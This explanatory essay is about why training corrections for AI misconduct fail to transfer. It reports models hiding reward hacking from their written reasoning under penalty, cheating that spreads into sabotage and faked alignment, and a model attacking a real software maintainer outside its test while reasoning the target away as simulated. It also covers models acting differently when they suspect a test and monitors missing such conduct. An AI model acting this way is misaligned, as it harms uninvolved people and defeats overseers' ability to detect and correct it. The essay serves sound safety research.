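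Google came across the same effect in a small training run, unconnected with any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

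If the 26% fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, the model took 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned fell only from 888 to about 801. So nearly all of the 61% fall was in how much the model wrote about shortcuts, and an overseer who tracked only what it wrote would have thought the penalty was working.

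The penalty may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, since models often discover more of them as training goes on. There is better evidence that it caused the model's silence about them. In a comparable run where whatever set the penalty could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

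The size of the effect may differ between models. Cheng points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could make it easier for them to leave things out. A model can also leave things out without intending to conceal them. If certain words lower the reward, training makes those words less probable, but the action that follows them can stay as probable as before.

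Finer feedback can therefore backfire with models in a way that it does not with students. When Andes marks a line of physics wrong, the student has to change that line, which is part of the work itself. A sentence in which a model considers cheating is only evidence about the work, so the model can delete the sentence and still cheat. Models that exploit step scores in mathematics also improve the scored steps without improving the result.

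A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record even without a penalty. Naru News describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint a quarter of the time on average. An overseer can still use the reasoning to find misconduct and work out its cause, as long as the training signal comes from something else.

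### Correction in conversation and misconduct in longer tasks

Some corrections also work only in the situations where the overseer applied them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Hubinger and colleagues (2025) started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They taught it about ways to cheat, using either specially written documents or its prompt, and trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

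The researchers did not expect the misconduct to spread, but the model also pretended to share its trainers' aims, cooperated with people who had malicious goals and tried to sabotage software, including the code for the study itself. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploitative habits models picked up in training carried over to new tasks, and that researchers could teach these habits to other models.

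MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the model with the usual safety training, which rewards responses that people prefer. The training prompts were ordinary conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in tests that resembled conversations, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model takes many actions using software tools.

This is strictly a failure of transfer, because both the task and the help changed. As with hints in the prompt, any improvement elsewhere depends on how the model generalises. Baum adds that if a model can tell safety training from training on tasks, it can learn to obey the rules only during safety training. The two sets of rewards would reinforce that pattern even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

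The remedies that worked included safety training on more varied prompts and preventing the cheating. Learning to cheat may not lead to wider misconduct in every model. When Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) repeated the experiment with openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, the models reliably learned to cheat, but wider misconduct appeared in only some models and runs.

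### A model that called an act harmful and did it anyway

An incident in July 2026 led to closer study of this gap between conversation and action. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity skills, with internet access on and some of Anthropic's safeguards off. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, although AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

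Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so the obvious explanation was that it mistakenly believed they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation without internet access. Models on long tasks periodically replace the record of their earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

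With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. The researchers also tried adding a section that told it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models' answers clearly conflicted with their actions.

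The models' reasoning may explain why correct answers did not lead to correct actions. When a model attacked, it considered the possible harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. When asked whether the maintainer was real, the models often gave reasons that did not support their conclusions. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for AI assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although people who use such assistants also write these files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

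Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because honest mistakes should sometimes lead to the opposite conclusion. They suggest that training that rewards completing tasks may be the cause, but say their evidence for this is indirect. In a separate investigation of other incidents, Anthropic also found that Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of this fault, and of recklessness, in earlier models.

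This kind of reasoning also makes misconduct harder to detect. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged a similar incident, because the model's false reasons made its actions look acceptable. Penalising the reasoning would not help, since it contained no admission of wrongdoing.

### Approved behaviour or the reasons for it

An overseer can correct a model's conduct by training it on approved behaviour or by teaching it why that behaviour is right. A reason is a kind of abstract hint. The instruction "Do not touch this project" settles only one case, just as giving the two values of t solves only one equation. A reason such as "Do not harm people who have not agreed to take part" covers cases the trainer never thought of, but the model has to recognise each one. If reasons work like other abstract hints, they should transfer better than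 examples, provided the model can apply them.

Examples of approved behaviour can shape conduct. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind took a version of Gemini that had learned only to predict text and trained it to imitate the company's usual collection of good responses. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from these two stages, not from later reinforcement learning. The team does not extend this finding to other families of models. The finding also provides little evidence about transfer, because the team was studying which stage of training produces the traits.

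In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method closer to teaching reasons. A model first answers requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, reasoning about how they apply. A judge selects the responses that follow the rules, and OpenAI then trains the model on those responses and their reasoning, with the rules removed from the prompt. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the judge scores the answers without seeing the reasoning, which avoids the problem Google ran into.

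The rules therefore work like a hint that the trainer removes before the update, as in self-teaching. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the method to discourage models from secretly breaking rules. In 26 kinds of test unlike those in training, the rate of covert misconduct by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%, even without the rules in the prompt. But comparing the same model before and after training cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of practising honest behaviour.

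MacDiarmid and colleagues have cleaner evidence that a model can learn more than the behaviour itself. In one version of their experiment, the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat on the programming tasks but did not develop the wider misconduct. The rewarded behaviour was much the same in both versions, so the prompt's description of that behaviour must have affected how it generalised. This supports one part of the case for giving a model reasons, which is that the meaning it attaches to an action can affect what it does outside training. It does not show that explaining why an action is wrong makes a model stop doing it.

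AISI's experiment counts against the simplest version of that idea. Mythos 5 recognised from the added information that the attack would harm a real person, and said so, but did not change its behaviour. With the direct instruction, it attacked in about one in eight samples instead of all of them. Similarly, students who used the Help Tutor got better at describing good help-seeking but did not do more of it on the paper test.

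The experiment shows that a model can have the right reason available and not use it. It did not train the model, so it cannot show that training on reasons would fail. The model may have lacked practice at applying the reason in the middle of a long task, when it conflicts with finishing. Deliberative alignment gives some of this practice, because the model trains on reasoning that applies the rules to particular requests, but safety training that consists only of conversations does not.

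The suitable correction also depends on the cause. Researchers at Anthropic argue that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and acts anyway. Explaining why the action is harmful might help the first model, as an explanation helps a student with a misconception, but the second already recognises the harm. Mythos 5 seems to have had both faults, since it never considered the harm in some attacks and explained it away in others.

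So the data only partly support treating reasons as abstract guidance. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks for the same time, some on approved actions alone and others on the same actions with reasons, and then compare the copies on unfamiliar agent tasks.

### When the model recognises the test

Such a comparison would still need a reliable test of conduct, but models increasingly recognise these tests. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a chance to attack someone outside the task. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage of an attack, and the main reason it wrote down when it did not.

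| Model | Reached the final stage | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

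Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to. It might attack more often if attacks were easier or if it were more capable. The number of attacks does not distinguish a model that is unwilling to misbehave from one that is unable to.

Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to the training.

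Awareness alone could produce a fall of this size. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and then in 20% of runs. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, the measured rate is 0.98 × 20% = 19.6%. If a later version suspects a test 95% of the time and is otherwise unchanged, the measured rate is 1%, although its conduct in real use has not improved.

An overseer could count only the runs without suspicion, but that would leave about 50 out of 1,000 runs of the later version. Even if none of those contained misconduct, the true rate could be nearly 6%. The overseer would also have to identify those runs from the model's written reasoning, which may omit the suspicion. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as a test of conduct 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned one in its reasoning.

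If a model can recognise when its conduct is being tested, this undermines the unaided test, on which the evidence about lasting improvement depends. For a mathematics problem, removing the hint is enough, because a model that recognises the test still has to find the answer. For conduct, recognising the test can itself act as a hint about how to behave, so the overseer may be measuring how well the model behaves with help rather than without it. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training also made the models more likely to recognise a test, and this recognition reduced misconduct, so the fall to 0.4% probably overstates the correction.

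Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack on the assumption that nobody real can come to harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. Good conduct is weaker evidence when the model has recognised the test.
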